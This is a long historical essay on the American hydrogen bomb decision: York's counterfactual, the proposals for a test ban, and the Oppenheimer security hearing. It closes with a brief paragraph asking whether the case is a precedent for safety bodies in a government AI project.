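In York's hypothetical, the United States gives up the Super for three and a half years and then builds it as fast as possible. That is close to what Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth recommended, since they opposed the weapon only "at this time". The six advisers in the majority wanted a promise never to build it, which the president in York's scenario would have had to break in August 1953.

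York also assumed that theorists would have kept working on the Super in the meantime, although it is unclear whether the majority wanted that. If Los Alamos had stopped that work entirely, the crash program of 1953 would have started from a weaker position than he supposed. His argument therefore supports reversible restraint, with research continuing.

York's reliance on fission bombs is a smaller problem for his argument. A Soviet superbomb of about 3 megatons, roughly the yield he estimated for the 1955 test, would have destroyed about 3.3 times the area that the King fission bomb could. That is an advantage against a very large city, but the majority's argument about retaliation would still have held, because the United States could have sent several bombs to the same target. York's calculation does not address how many bombers would have survived a surprise attack, which was McMahon's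 best objection, but an American superbomb would not have solved that problem either.

The timing of the Layer Cake test also mattered, and York took its actual date, August 1953, as given. If the Soviets had tested it in 1952, as originally scheduled, they might have done so before the American King test. Americans would then have faced a Soviet bomb more powerful than any of their own, at least for a time.

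### Could both sides count on finding the idea?

York's dates depend on how hard it was to think of the Teller-Ulam design. He expected the Americans to find it within about two and a half years of starting in earnest, and the Soviets to take much longer without the Mike test to prompt them. It is not obvious why it would have been so much harder for the Soviets.

Bethe thought a workable hydrogen bomb design was hard for anyone to find. He wrote in 1952 that the American design had come from "a series of accidents", including the choice of method for the George test of 1951. Los Alamos had considered three ways of getting energy from the fission bomb to the fusion fuel and happened to choose radiation, which Teller then adapted for the Super. Bethe thought it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviets had followed a similar path. But Teller described the design as a natural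 outgrowth of earlier work, which more effort would have produced sooner.

If Bethe was right, the crash program of 1953 might have taken much longer than York allowed. York's alternative history includes the 1951 test of the boosted bomb, but George was a response to the Soviet atomic test and part of the effort to build the Super, so it might not have happened. The Soviets would probably have been stuck too, though, with nothing more powerful than the Layer Cake. If Teller was right, both countries would have found the design fairly soon, and the result would have looked like York's worst plausible case.

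York did not consider the dangerous case, in which the Soviets were lucky and the Americans were not. The United States would then have been behind by years instead of months, and its fission stockpile would have had to deter the Soviets for much longer than York planned for. This was unlikely, since the United States had more experience and better computers, but nobody could have ruled it out in January 1950.

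### Did the Soviets learn from Mike?

York thought that the Soviets would have been slower without the Mike test, because they learned from the explosion that there was a much better way to build a hydrogen bomb, and the fallout may have helped them work out what it was.

Hirsch and Mathews developed the second reason in detail. Fusion fuel burning at very high density releases enormous numbers of neutrons in a small space. Nearby heavy atoms rapidly absorb many of these neutrons and turn into isotopes and elements that do not occur in nature. American scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in Mike's debris. By measuring the proportions of such products, a chemist could work out that the fuel had been strongly compressed. Bethe called this compression the "key to the whole business".

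Scientists had learned how a hydrogen bomb worked from test debris at least once. British scientists told Bethe in 1960 that they had discovered the secret of compression by studying debris from the Soviet test of 1955, using samples the United States had given them. Bethe thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to learn from Mike and build their own bomb, and their 1955 test came three years after Mike. But he admitted that he could not prove they had learned from it, and Hirsch and Mathews did not claim to know.

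A Soviet physics journal published a translation of their article in 1991, in an issue for Sakharov's seventieth birthday, and Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov (1996) replied in the same journal with *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*. The historian David Holloway, whose book *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is a standard account of the Soviet program, found that the Soviets had reached the design through their own scientific work. Soviet equipment for collecting and analysing debris seems not to have been good enough in 1952 to reveal the secret. The British case shows what a capable laboratory could do with samples from 1955, but it is not evidence about Soviet laboratories in 1952.

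If Holloway is right, one of York's two reasons for expecting a Soviet delay fails. The other still has some force, since the Mike test showed the Soviets that an explosion of many megatons was possible. But York's best guess of 1957 or 1958 now looks too late, and his worst plausible case looks more likely than he thought. This does not overturn his conclusion, because he argued that the United States would have been safe even in that case.

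### The political objection

Bundy accepted York's argument on technical but not political grounds, because he expected that an apparent Soviet breakthrough would severely damage a president who had renounced the Super.

In August 1953 the Soviets announced that they had a hydrogen bomb. Strauss, by then the Commission's chairman, played this down by telling the public that American tests in 1951 and 1952 had involved similar reactions. In York's alternative history, he could have mentioned only the boosted bomb. He would have had to explain to Congress and allied governments why the United States had decided not to build a weapon that the Soviets now said they had. Explaining accurately how the Soviet Layer Cake differed from a superbomb would probably not have reassured many people.

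York and Bundy can both be right, because York was asking whether the country would have been safe and Bundy was asking whether a president could have kept to the policy. Dean and McMahon had worried about this loss of confidence in 1949, and the Committee had no answer to it. The best remedy would have been to get something from the Soviets in return for restraint, or at least to show that they had refused.

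### A test ban without inspectors

Bundy thought that Fermi and Rabi had come very close to proposing a test ban. Each government would have agreed not to set off any thermonuclear explosion large enough to put debris into the international atmosphere. The United States could have checked for violations using the aircraft and filters that had detected the first Soviet atomic test, without the access to Soviet territory that the 1946 American plan required.

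Since nobody could be sure a hydrogen bomb would work without exploding one, a ban on testing would have been enough, and both countries could have continued their calculations. Bundy admitted that he had worked out the details of this plan in hindsight, but he thought that "one more discussion" could have turned the Fermi-Rabi pledge into such a plan. He could also point to the 1963 treaty against atmospheric tests, which had lasted almost twenty years without inspectors when he wrote.

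The ban would have been harder to draft than he suggested. A ban on every thermonuclear reaction would have stopped the 1951 test of the boosted bomb, which Fermi and Rabi themselves supported. If the ban had exempted boosted bombs, the Soviets could have argued that it also exempted the Layer Cake, which used a relatively large amount of fissionable material to ignite a small amount of fusion fuel. The two governments would have needed to agree on a limit, perhaps on total yield, and to trust debris and blast measurements to reveal violations. American scientists managed to distinguish a Layer Cake from a superbomb in 1953, so detecting violations would have been difficult but not hopeless.

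The timing of a thermonuclear test ban mattered more than its wording. Bundy wrote that it was "then or never", since a ban could prevent the hydrogen bomb only if it took effect before the first successful test. Once a country had a proven design, it could build bombs without testing again.

### The attempt of 1952

Another chance for restraint came before the Mike test, in April 1952, when Acheson appointed a panel to advise the State Department on disarmament, with Oppenheimer as chairman. The other members were Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, and two former State Department officials, John Dickey and Joseph Johnson. Bundy became its executive secretary. When he later argued for a test ban, he was therefore siding with people he had worked with, although he was candid about the weaknesses of the case.

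On 6 May, Bush suggested that the United States could tell the Soviets it would not test a hydrogen bomb if they promised not to test one either, according to the US State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). Americans would then find out whether the Soviets kept their word, without inspecting their territory. Bush said he meant this only as an example of the kind of arrangement that was possible. Dulles also suggested that each country open one factory to neutral inspectors and that each invite the other to an atomic test.

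John Ferguson, of the policy planning staff, objected to Bush's idea. The United States had been telling the world that no disarmament agreement could work without disclosure and inspection. If it now proposed one without them, he argued, many people would conclude that they were not essential. He was worried about the proposal's effect on the American position in other negotiations, and his objection had little to do with whether a test ban would work. That worry helps explain why the government had been slow to consider the idea.

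The panel took up the proposal and argued for postponing Mike. Its members thought that a successful test would prove to the Soviets that the weapon was possible and push them to match it. They also thought that the United States and Western Europe had more targets suitable for hydrogen bombs than the Soviet side, and that the American lead in atomic bombs made it safe to wait. Mike was due three days before a presidential election in which Truman was not running, and Bush added that a government about to leave office should not commit its successor to a more dangerous world.

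Bush also had a technical reason. He remembered from his 1949 review how much American laboratories had learned from the debris of the first Soviet atomic test about the type of bomb and how the Soviets had made it. He expected the Soviets to learn as much from Mike. This was a natural inference, though he probably overestimated their ability.

Nitze argued against the panel. He thought the Soviets would use a ban to catch up and then break it. This was his strongest objection, since a ban would have let them continue their research in secret while the Americans held back a device that was almost ready. He also thought that the United States might not always be able to detect a violation from outside, and that the Soviets would refuse any inspection that became necessary. Finally, he hoped that an American hydrogen bomb might frighten the Soviets into accepting disarmament, but they responded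 to Mike by building their own.

The panel found no support in Washington. By September even Smyth, who had voted against the Super in 1949, was suggesting ways to exploit the test for psychological effect. Acheson and Robert Lovett, the new secretary of defense, dismissed the panel's proposal at a National Security Council meeting in October, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers on it. The proposal never reached Truman. Bundy thought Acheson was almost surely right that by then nobody could stop the test.

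Truman's concern about the timing of the test was the election, not a test ban, but accounts differ on whether he wanted a short delay. Bundy wrote that Truman thought any postponement until after the election would let politics affect national security. Galison and Bernstein found that he did try to have the test put off for a few days to keep it out of the campaign, but failed because the Commission's advisers thought even that would be too wasteful. He seems to have been willing to accept a delay for technical reasons but not to order one himself.

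In 1954 Vannevar Bush testified that the Mike test had ended the chance of the only kind of agreement he thought possible with Russia, a ban on tests. He said a ban would have been "self-policing" because everyone would have known of a violation immediately. He called the failure to try for one "a grave error".

### Would Stalin have agreed?

Sakharov gave the most direct evidence from the Soviet side. He wrote in his memoirs, published in 1990, that Stalin and Beria already understood what the new weapon could do and that nothing would have persuaded them to give it up. He believed that if the United States had abandoned or suspended its work, they would have seen this as either a trick or a sign of stupidity and weakness, and either way would have carried on and tried to take advantage of it.

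Sakharov's judgment deserves a lot of weight. He worked at the centre of the Soviet program, and he later lost his privileges and his freedom for criticising the government, so he had little reason to excuse the Americans who wanted the bomb. He also supported limits on nuclear testing. But he was a physicist who did not decide Soviet policy, and he was inferring how its leaders would have reacted.

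His account leaves little basis for the majority's hope of "providing by example some limitations on the totality of war". It is weaker evidence against a test ban, because he was describing how the Soviets would have responded if the Americans had stopped on their own. A ban would have given Stalin something in return. In 1950 the United States had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union and seemed likely to get a hydrogen bomb first, so an agreement that kept both countries from having one would have protected Stalin from a much stronger enemy.

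Stalin would probably still have refused. A superbomb was an attractive way for a country with few atomic bombs to make up for having fewer, as Lawrence and Alvarez had argued in 1949. By the time Bush made his proposal, the Soviet government had already ordered a thermonuclear test for the following March, and Stalin would have had to cancel it trusting an American promise. Holloway also thought the Soviets were unlikely to respond favourably to a test ban.

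York thought American restraint in 1950 might have delayed the superbomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, who were both more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been. He gave this much less than an even chance, but thought the benefit would have been great enough to justify a small risk.

Eisenhower's record offers some support for this. After Bravo's fallout caused protests around the world, he and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles seriously considered asking the Soviets for a halt to testing. Eisenhower told the National Security Council in May 1954 that without a halt, the world might go on thinking Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But Strauss, the secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs all opposed the idea, and in June he reluctantly took their advice. He might have found it easier to overrule them if neither country yet had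 a superbomb, though he would have faced the same advisers.

### What Truman could have tried

Bundy thought Truman decided correctly on the choice his officials gave him, but that they should have given him a better one. Soviet evidence that has come out since 1982 strengthens the case that Truman chose correctly, because it shows that the Soviets were going ahead with a hydrogen bomb and that an American renunciation would not have stopped them.

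It weakens the second part less than one might expect. Bundy complained that nobody had explored the idea of a test ban. He never claimed that Stalin would have accepted one, or even that a world without hydrogen bombs would have been better in every way. His complaint depends on how much the United States stood to lose by asking, which was little.

A test ban did not require either government to stop work before it had something to test. Arneson's warning that negotiations might take two years was a good argument against stopping work during the talks, but not against proposing a test ban. The first American thermonuclear experiment, George, took place in May 1951, fifteen months after Truman's announcement, and Mike followed eighteen months later. Truman could have ordered the research in January 1950, offered a test ban through the secret channel that Dean had proposed, and waited two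 years for an answer without delaying Mike. At worst he would have had to postpone George or persuade the Soviets to exempt it.

Truman could also have asked for better technical information before deciding. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the calculations that discredited the old design in 1950 "could have been done earlier", because the data were already available. Richard Garwin, the physicist who designed an important experiment on how fast the fuel would react, thought scientists could have made those measurements earlier too. If they had done this work sooner, Truman would have known before his decision that neither country was likely to get a Super soon by the only known method.

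The government considered one other form of restraint that winter, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Kennan's paper in favour of it reached Acheson after Truman had made up his mind. Bethe and eleven other physicists publicly appealed for such a promise, and even Nitze thought the State Department should probably support it. Nobody proposed it to Truman, and the idea disappeared as the armed forces insisted on keeping nuclear superiority they could use. Bundy thought it mainly distracted people from the Fermi-Rabi proposal. The promise would have limited how the United States used hydrogen bombs but would not have stopped either country from building them.

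An offer to Moscow would have carried some political risk, because McMahon would have attacked it and officials like Ferguson would have complained that it undermined the American demand for inspection. But the public might have accepted it more readily than Acheson assumed. In a March 1950 poll that Galison and Bernstein cite, 68 percent of Americans favoured seeking international control before going ahead with the hydrogen bomb and 23 percent were against, though more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail.

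## What happened to the advisers afterward?

Oppenheimer was the only one of the advisers who lost his security clearance. In June 1954 the Commission, by then chaired by Strauss, voted four to one to end his access to secret atomic information. The board that heard his case had held his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb against him, but the commissioners said they based their decision on his character and his Communist associations. His lies to security officers in 1943 gave the commissioners real grounds. But the government had known about those lies for years, and his opponents revived them largely because of the advice he had given since the war.

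### New members and a second laboratory

Oppenheimer and Conant considered resigning after Truman's announcement, but Acheson urged them to stay and to avoid a public argument. Fermi, Seaborg and Rowe left the Committee when their fixed terms ended in 1950, and Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge left when theirs ended in the summer of 1952. These departures are therefore not evidence that Truman was punishing them.

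Oppenheimer stayed on as a consultant to the Commission and kept his clearance, but the Commission hardly used him. *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Campbell, 1954) quotes a count of three consultations in about two years, each lasting two days.

By some accounts, Galison and Bernstein write, Conant lost the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences because of his position on the bomb. Eisenhower still sent him to Germany as American high commissioner in 1953.

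The Committee also lost an argument over whether to create a second weapons laboratory. After resigning from Los Alamos, Teller lobbied for a laboratory to compete with it. Oppenheimer's Committee advised against one, but Teller succeeded, and the new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952. Two months later, Los Alamos exploded Mike, the first hydrogen bomb, which it had developed without Livermore's help.

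*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history that reproduces many of the case documents, describes how Oppenheimer made new enemies in the Air Force through his work on two studies. In 1951 he contributed to Project Vista, which recommended defending Western Europe with many small fission bombs instead of relying only on large hydrogen bombs. The following summer he played a minor part in a study that called for better air defences. The Air Force wanted money for long-range bombers and saw both recommendations as threats.

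Oppenheimer's quarrel with Strauss was partly personal. In 1949 Strauss opposed sending radioactive isotopes abroad, and Oppenheimer humiliated him by making light of his worries at a congressional hearing. When Eisenhower made Strauss the Commission's chairman in 1953, Strauss told the president he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the program.

### Borden's letter

Borden, the Joint Committee's former executive director, had studied Oppenheimer's security file since 1950. The committee's history of the hydrogen bomb program, which he had arranged, named Oppenheimer as a primary cause of delay. On 7 November 1953, after leaving government, Borden wrote to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent.

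Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* lists some of Borden's reasons for suspecting Oppenheimer, including Oppenheimer's Communist associations, his donations to Communist causes, his false statements to security officers and his stand on the hydrogen bomb. Borden therefore treated advice that the Commission had requested as a sign of possible treason, although seven other men had given the same advice.

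The FBI found that Borden had distorted many of the facts, but it still considered Oppenheimer a serious security threat. One of the Commission's security officials called the allegations "a rehash of old stuff". Eisenhower was also doubtful, but he could not safely ignore Borden's letter because Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was accusing officials of protecting Communists, might learn of it. On 3 December the president ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret information.

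Strauss and Kenneth Nichols, the Commission's general manager, hoped that Oppenheimer would leave quietly. On 21 December they showed him a list of charges, discussed whether he might resign and gave him less than a day to decide. He refused because he thought resigning would mean agreeing that he was unfit to serve the government. In his formal answer the following March, *Robert Oppenheimer's Letter Replying to Charges Against Him*, Oppenheimer (1954) wrote that he had no wish to remain an adviser if nobody needed his advice, but that he could not accept the suggestion that he was unfit.

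### The charge about the hydrogen bomb

*K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (Nichols, 1953), a letter dated 23 December, set out the charges against Oppenheimer. Most concerned his life before and during the war, but in the last paragraph Nichols wrote that Oppenheimer had "strongly opposed" developing the hydrogen bomb, and that the opposition he led "has definitely slowed down its development".

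Nichols's paragraph on the hydrogen bomb mixed two different kinds of accusation. It listed the reasons Oppenheimer had given against the bomb, which it was his job as an adviser to give: that it was immoral, politically undesirable and not feasible, and that the country lacked the staff and facilities for it. But it also accused him of actions, some of which would have been obstruction if the charges were true: continuing to oppose the project after Truman's decision, declining to cooperate fully, persuading other scientists not to join, and circulating the Committee's reports at Los Alamos to turn its leaders against the bomb.

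The charge that Oppenheimer had called the bomb infeasible also contradicted the Committee's five-year estimate, which Nichols had quoted a few lines earlier.

On 6 April 1954, before the hearing began, McCarthy said on television that the hydrogen bomb had been held up for eighteen months, and asked whether traitors were responsible. The next day Eisenhower told reporters that there had been no delay. Nichols's letter was still secret, so the reporters could not ask him why his own officials had accused Oppenheimer of causing a delay.

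### How the Commission ran the hearing

A board of three held the hearing from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Gordon Gray, the president of the University of North Carolina, chaired the board, and the other members were Thomas Morgan, an industrialist, and Ward Evans, a chemist. They heard 40 witnesses, whose testimony filled more than 3,000 pages.

An order Eisenhower had signed in April 1953 required that a person's employment be "clearly consistent" with national security, so any serious doubt counted against the employee. Oppenheimer's hearing was not a trial, and nobody had to prove that he had committed a crime.

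Even by that standard the process was unfair. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* gives a detailed account of what Strauss and his allies did:

- Strauss chose the board members himself, largely because he thought they would vote against Oppenheimer. He would also vote on the case at the end, as one of the five commissioners.
- The FBI bugged the offices of Oppenheimer's lawyers. During the first half of 1954 an FBI official carried at least 273 wiretap reports to Strauss or to Roger Robb, the trial lawyer who presented the case against Oppenheimer.
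- The board spent a week with Robb reading the files before the hearing began. Oppenheimer's lawyers could not attend and did not see much of this material.
- Nichols refused to give the defence documents it asked for. Robb then had many of them declassified during the hearing so that he could surprise witnesses with them.

One set of withheld papers concerned the Commission's 1947 decision to clear Oppenheimer after reviewing his FBI file. They were among the best evidence in his favour because they showed that earlier commissioners had considered many of the same facts. Garrison (1954), Oppenheimer's chief lawyer, complained in *June 9, 1954*, a letter to Nichols, that the Commission supplied the relevant minutes only on the thirteenth day of the hearing. Robb questioned Lilienthal, who had been chairman in 1947, about steps he had taken then and no longer remembered.

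Commissioner Campbell defended the Commission by pointing out that Oppenheimer had four lawyers, could call and cross-examine witnesses, received several extensions and did not challenge any member of the board. He also blamed the defence for its lawyers' lack of clearance, because Garrison had first discussed clearance in January but did not submit the papers until 26 March.

Garrison's delay was a mistake, but it does not fully explain why he had no clearance when the hearing opened seventeen days later, since Strauss had helped Robb get clearance in eight. Campbell's other points are also less persuasive now. The defence could hardly have challenged the board's week with Robb effectively without knowing what Robb had shown its members, and nobody on Oppenheimer's side knew about the wiretaps.

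### What the witnesses said about the advice

Oppenheimer defended the Committee's 1949 report but did not claim that his views had stayed the same. Gray asked Oppenheimer when his moral objections to the hydrogen bomb had developed. Oppenheimer answered that they grew as he realised that the country would tend to use any weapon it had. He said he had supported the work in 1951 because Teller and Ulam's design was "technically sweet", and he doubted that the Committee would have written in the same tone in 1949 if it had known about the design.

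This was honest, but it weakened the moral case, because a board member could reasonably wonder how deep the objection had been if a clever idea could overcome it. But changing his mind about the bomb did not make Oppenheimer a security risk. If anything, his support in 1951 was evidence against the charge that he had kept obstructing the program.

Teller gave the most damaging testimony of any scientist. He told the board that he assumed Oppenheimer was loyal, and Robb then asked whether Oppenheimer was a security risk. *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* records Teller's answer that he had often found Oppenheimer's actions "confused and complicated" and wanted the country's vital interests in hands "which I understand better, and therefore trust more". When Gray later asked about clearance, Teller said that if the question was Oppenheimer's wisdom and judgment since 1945,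 it would be wiser not to grant it.

Teller recommended denying Oppenheimer clearance because he distrusted his judgment, and their main disagreements since 1945 had been about the hydrogen bomb. He did not accuse Oppenheimer of revealing secrets or say that he was likely to. If the board had adopted Teller's standard, an adviser could have lost his clearance for giving advice that others thought unwise.

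In an interview with Web of Stories many years later, Teller said he regretted his answer, though he did not think he could have said less under oath. He wished he had explained himself more fully. He also remembered Oppenheimer's lawyer asking the question, but it was Robb.

Ernest Lawrence was due to testify against Oppenheimer too, but he fell ill. Several of Oppenheimer's former colleagues on the Committee defended him. Rowe, who had signed the majority opinion in 1949, said of Oppenheimer's lies in 1943 that a man of his character would not make the same mistake twice.

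### The board finds him loyal but unenthusiastic

All three board members found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets. Gray also said the board had no evidence that he had been a spy. But on 27 May Gray and Morgan recommended against restoring his clearance. According to a 1 June press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, they gave four reasons: serious disregard for security requirements, susceptibility to influence, "disturbing conduct" in the hydrogen bomb program and a lack of candour in his testimony.

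The board rejected part of the hydrogen bomb charge, finding that Oppenheimer had not openly opposed the project or declined to cooperate after Truman's decision. But Gray and Morgan faulted him for not telling other scientists that he had given up his earlier opposition. They thought this had hurt recruitment, and that with his enthusiastic support the project would have gone ahead with "considerably more vigor". They also concluded that the bomb's opponents had delayed the start of a concerted effort. Time's *A Matter of Character* quotes them as calling Oppenheimer the "most experienced, most powerful and most effective" of these opponents, a phrase they took almost word for word from Nichols's charges.

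The finding of delay was weak. Truman gave his order less than four months after Strauss's first memorandum on the Super, so the Committee's advice could not have delayed it by more than that. After the order, the main obstacle was the lack of a workable design. Oppenheimer's support might have brought more good physicists to Los Alamos, but nobody could show that they would have found a design sooner.

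Even if Gray and Morgan were right about recruitment, they were blaming Oppenheimer for failing to promote a policy he had advised against. An adviser should not sabotage a decision once the president has made it, but there is much less reason to require him to campaign for it. Gray and Morgan admitted that his motives were not disloyal, but wrote that "whatever the motivation", he had affected the country's security interests. By that reasoning, almost any influential adviser who gave wrong advice could be judged a security risk.

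Evans dissented, writing that Oppenheimer "did not hinder the development of the H-bomb" and that nothing in the testimony showed he had. He thought Oppenheimer was less of a security risk than in 1947, when the Commission had cleared him. Evans worried about the decision's effect on American science and predicted that it would be "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country."

### The Commission gives different reasons

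In his recommendation of 12 June, Nichols shifted the case from Oppenheimer's opinions to his Communist activities and associations, his false statements and his obstruction of security officers. He wrote that he found no "sinister motives" in Oppenheimer's attitude to the hydrogen bomb, and that he had considered the subject only as evidence of whether Oppenheimer told the truth. Nichols did not show the recommendation to Oppenheimer's lawyers, so they could not answer it before the commissioners voted. The commissioners had already refused to hear oral argument and had given Garrison four days to submit a written brief.

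On 29 June the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) announced its decision. Strauss, Campbell and Eugene Zuckert signed the majority opinion, and Thomas Murray agreed with the result for different reasons. The majority cited "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character and associations with Communists that went beyond "tolerable limits of prudence".

Their most serious evidence was the Chevalier incident. In the winter of 1942-43 Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French literature at Berkeley, told Oppenheimer that a chemical engineer named George Eltenton could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused to provide any. He waited about eight months before reporting the approach, then invented a story about three approaches and would not name Chevalier. He gave the name in December 1943, when General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, ordered him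 to.

At the hearing Oppenheimer admitted that he had made up the 1943 story. The majority replied that he had committed a crime either way, by lying to a federal officer in 1943 or by committing perjury in 1954. They also objected that he had stayed friends with Chevalier and visited him in Paris in December 1953. They listed five other instances of false or inconsistent statements, mostly about left-wing students and acquaintances.

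The majority also wrote that neither they nor the Gray board had attached importance to Oppenheimer's opinions in the 1949 debate. That was plainly wrong about the board, which had made his conduct in the hydrogen bomb program one of its four reasons for ruling against him. The majority themselves faulted Oppenheimer for not telling the Commission about Seaborg's letter and for testifying that he did not know Seaborg's view. This complaint was about his honesty, not his opinion of the bomb, but it still drew on the 1949 debate.

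Murray (1954) voted against Oppenheimer but, in a separate opinion, defended an adviser's freedom more strongly than anyone else who voted that way. He thought Oppenheimer had been wrong about the hydrogen bomb but argued that errors of judgment could not justify denying a clearance. He also thought scientists had every right to raise moral objections, although they had no special authority on moral questions. He wrote that a government could command a citizen's service but not his enthusiasm, and that "lack of enthusiasm is not a justiciable matter".

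Murray was the only commissioner who called Oppenheimer disloyal. He defined loyalty, for someone in the atomic program, as strict obedience to its security rules. By that definition, Oppenheimer had been disloyal simply by continuing to associate with Communists, even if he told them nothing. The board had found him loyal in the ordinary sense of the word.

Smyth (1954) argued in his dissent that the purpose of a clearance was to protect secrets, so the Commission should ask only whether Oppenheimer was likely to reveal any. Investigators had followed him, read his mail and listened to his telephone calls for much of the previous eleven years, with "enthusiastic amateur help from powerful personal enemies". They had found no sign that he had ever given away a secret.

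Smyth called the Chevalier lie inexcusable but pointed out that it was eleven years old and that Oppenheimer had given the same account since 1946. He thought most of the other contradictions were lapses of memory and that some rested on a garbled transcript. He asked why Oppenheimer would have deliberately hidden Seaborg's letter and then handed it to the Commission with his files. Seaborg had also raised no objection when the Committee reviewed its report in December 1949.

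Smyth's test is better for deciding whether a particular person is dangerous, but the majority's is easier to defend as a general rule, because a security system cannot work well if senior officials decide for themselves when to tell investigators the truth. However, a general rule should be enforced against everyone at the time of the offence, and the government had kept Oppenheimer in its most sensitive positions for a decade after he lied.

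### Was Oppenheimer punished for his advice?

The best evidence that Oppenheimer was not punished for his advice is that none of the seven men who joined him in advising against a crash program lost his clearance. Rabi, who had called the weapon evil, chaired the Committee during Oppenheimer's security hearing, and Conant, who had led the opposition, was representing Eisenhower in Germany. If the government had wanted to punish the advice, it could have started with them. Unlike the others, Oppenheimer had Communist connections and had lied to a security officer about an attempt at espionage.

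In the essay *Oppenheimer*, Wellerstein (2022), a historian of nuclear secrecy, calls the motive for the proceeding a sham and the hearing "deliberately and decisively unfair". But he finds it very hard to say that Oppenheimer met the standards for a nuclear clearance in 1954. Oppenheimer's brother, wife, former girlfriend and several students had been Communists or close to the party. He had lied repeatedly to security officers, and when the board asked why, he said he had been an idiot. Wellerstein thinks the Commission would probably have revoked the clearance even if it had followed its own rules.

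Oppenheimer's past does not explain why the government acted against him in 1953, since many of the facts were in the file that the commissioners, including Strauss, had considered in 1947 when they decided to keep him. His later visits to Chevalier were new, and the hearing brought out more detail about his lies. Eisenhower had also tightened the security rules for everyone, and McCarthy had made old Communist connections politically dangerous. But Borden, who reopened the case, had spent years blaming Oppenheimer for delays to the hydrogen bomb, and Strauss, who pursued the case, had opposed him on the bomb and on much else.

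The Commission could also have stopped using Oppenheimer as an adviser simply by letting his clearance expire at the end of June 1954. It had consulted him for only six days in two years. In March Garrison proposed restoring the clearance and leaving it unused until it expired, but Strauss and Nichols refused. The Commission announced its decision on 29 June, a day before the clearance would have run out. The decision did very little for security and badly damaged Oppenheimer's reputation and influence.

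Most likely, Oppenheimer's past made it possible to remove him, and his advice and personal quarrels gave powerful people a reason to do it. An adviser with the same opinions and a clean file would probably have kept his clearance. A physicist with Oppenheimer's file but no influence on policy probably would have too, at least if he had no enemies as determined as Strauss and Borden, though this is less certain because the government dismissed many obscure people in those years over their associations.

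### Did later advisers hold back?

Many people predicted that the Oppenheimer case would make scientists less candid when advising the government. Garrison asked how a scientist could risk advising the government if a security board might later weigh "the degree of his enthusiasm" for an official program. The council of the American Physical Society, whose president was Bethe, warned that advisers might start giving advice that was politically safe instead of technically sound. One newspaper quoted in Papers Past's *Varied Press Reaction To Oppenheimer Case* called the board's reasoning "a formula for intellectual dishonesty".

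These were predictions, and there is much less evidence of what advisers actually did. Wellerstein tells of a friend, Ed Friedman, who tried to organise a protest for Oppenheimer as an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1954. His professors told him to keep his head down if he wanted to avoid political trouble. Their warning shows that some academics were afraid, but not that advisers changed their recommendations. Harold Green, the Commission lawyer who had drafted the charges, resigned after the decision, so the government lost at least one employee over the case.

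Oppenheimer's security hearing did not intimidate other scientists. Most of the scientific staff at Los Alamos publicly supported him, even though they needed clearances to do their jobs. Rabi remained chairman of the General Advisory Committee until 1956. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House. Rabi and Bethe, who had both opposed the Super, were among those who advised him to seek a ban on nuclear tests, less than four years after the hearing. Eisenhower suspended American testing in 1958.

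This is good evidence that the case did not silence scientific advisers in general, but weaker evidence about people with less protection. Rabi and Bethe were famous and had no record like Oppenheimer's. A younger scientist who had joined a left-wing group in the 1930s had much more reason to avoid offending officials, or to avoid advisory work altogether. He would probably leave no record of the advice he did not give, so historians cannot easily measure the effect.

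The commissioners rejected Gray and Morgan's view that an adviser had to support a policy enthusiastically after losing the argument, the principle that had most alarmed scientists. The three who signed the majority opinion denied that Oppenheimer's opinions in 1949 had mattered, and Campbell added that they were "not relevant to the inquiry". Murray rejected the test of enthusiasm outright, and Smyth found no support for the hydrogen bomb charges. But an adviser who read the case closely could still learn that opponents might search his past for other grounds to use against him.

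The way the Commission published the hearing gave advisers a more specific reason for caution, because scientists who spoke frankly to the government in private could no longer be confident that their words would stay private. Gray had assured witnesses more than thirty times that the hearing was confidential. In June the Commission released the full transcript, 992 printed pages, without asking the witnesses' permission. Green later wrote that Strauss had learned from a bug that Oppenheimer's lawyers feared publication, and wanted to use it to bring the other commissioners into line.

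### The decision is vacated

Oppenheimer remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but he never again advised the government on nuclear weapons. In 1963 the Commission gave him its Enrico Fermi Award. Seaborg, whose letter the commissioners had used against Oppenheimer in 1954, was by then the Commission's chairman. The award did not restore Oppenheimer's clearance. He died in 1967.

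On 16 December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the secretary of energy, vacated the 1954 decision. Her department had inherited the Commission's responsibilities. Granholm (2022), in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, said that the Commission had used "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations". In the order she concluded that these failures were "material to the fairness of the proceeding". Will Thomas, a reader, pointed out in a reply to Wellerstein that nearly half the Senate and every living director of Los Alamos had asked for a review.

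Granholm praised Oppenheimer's loyalty but did not rule on whether he should have kept his clearance. Wellerstein thinks she had a practical reason not to, since rejecting the findings about his character might have suggested to current employees that they could lie to security officers. Instead, she overturned the decision on the grounds that the Commission had broken its own rules, which left the standards for today's clearance holders unchanged.

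## Is the case a precedent for safety bodies in a government AI project?

The hydrogen bomb decision is a good precedent for how officials treat unwelcome advice when they think a rival is catching up. But an AI safety body would most need to answer whether people could control a system they were about to build, and the case is a weak precedent for that. The Committee judged whether a weapon ought to exist, and nobody in 1949 feared that the bomb would act on its own. The Committee also had no power to stop the project, so its defeat does not show that a body with that power would lose too.

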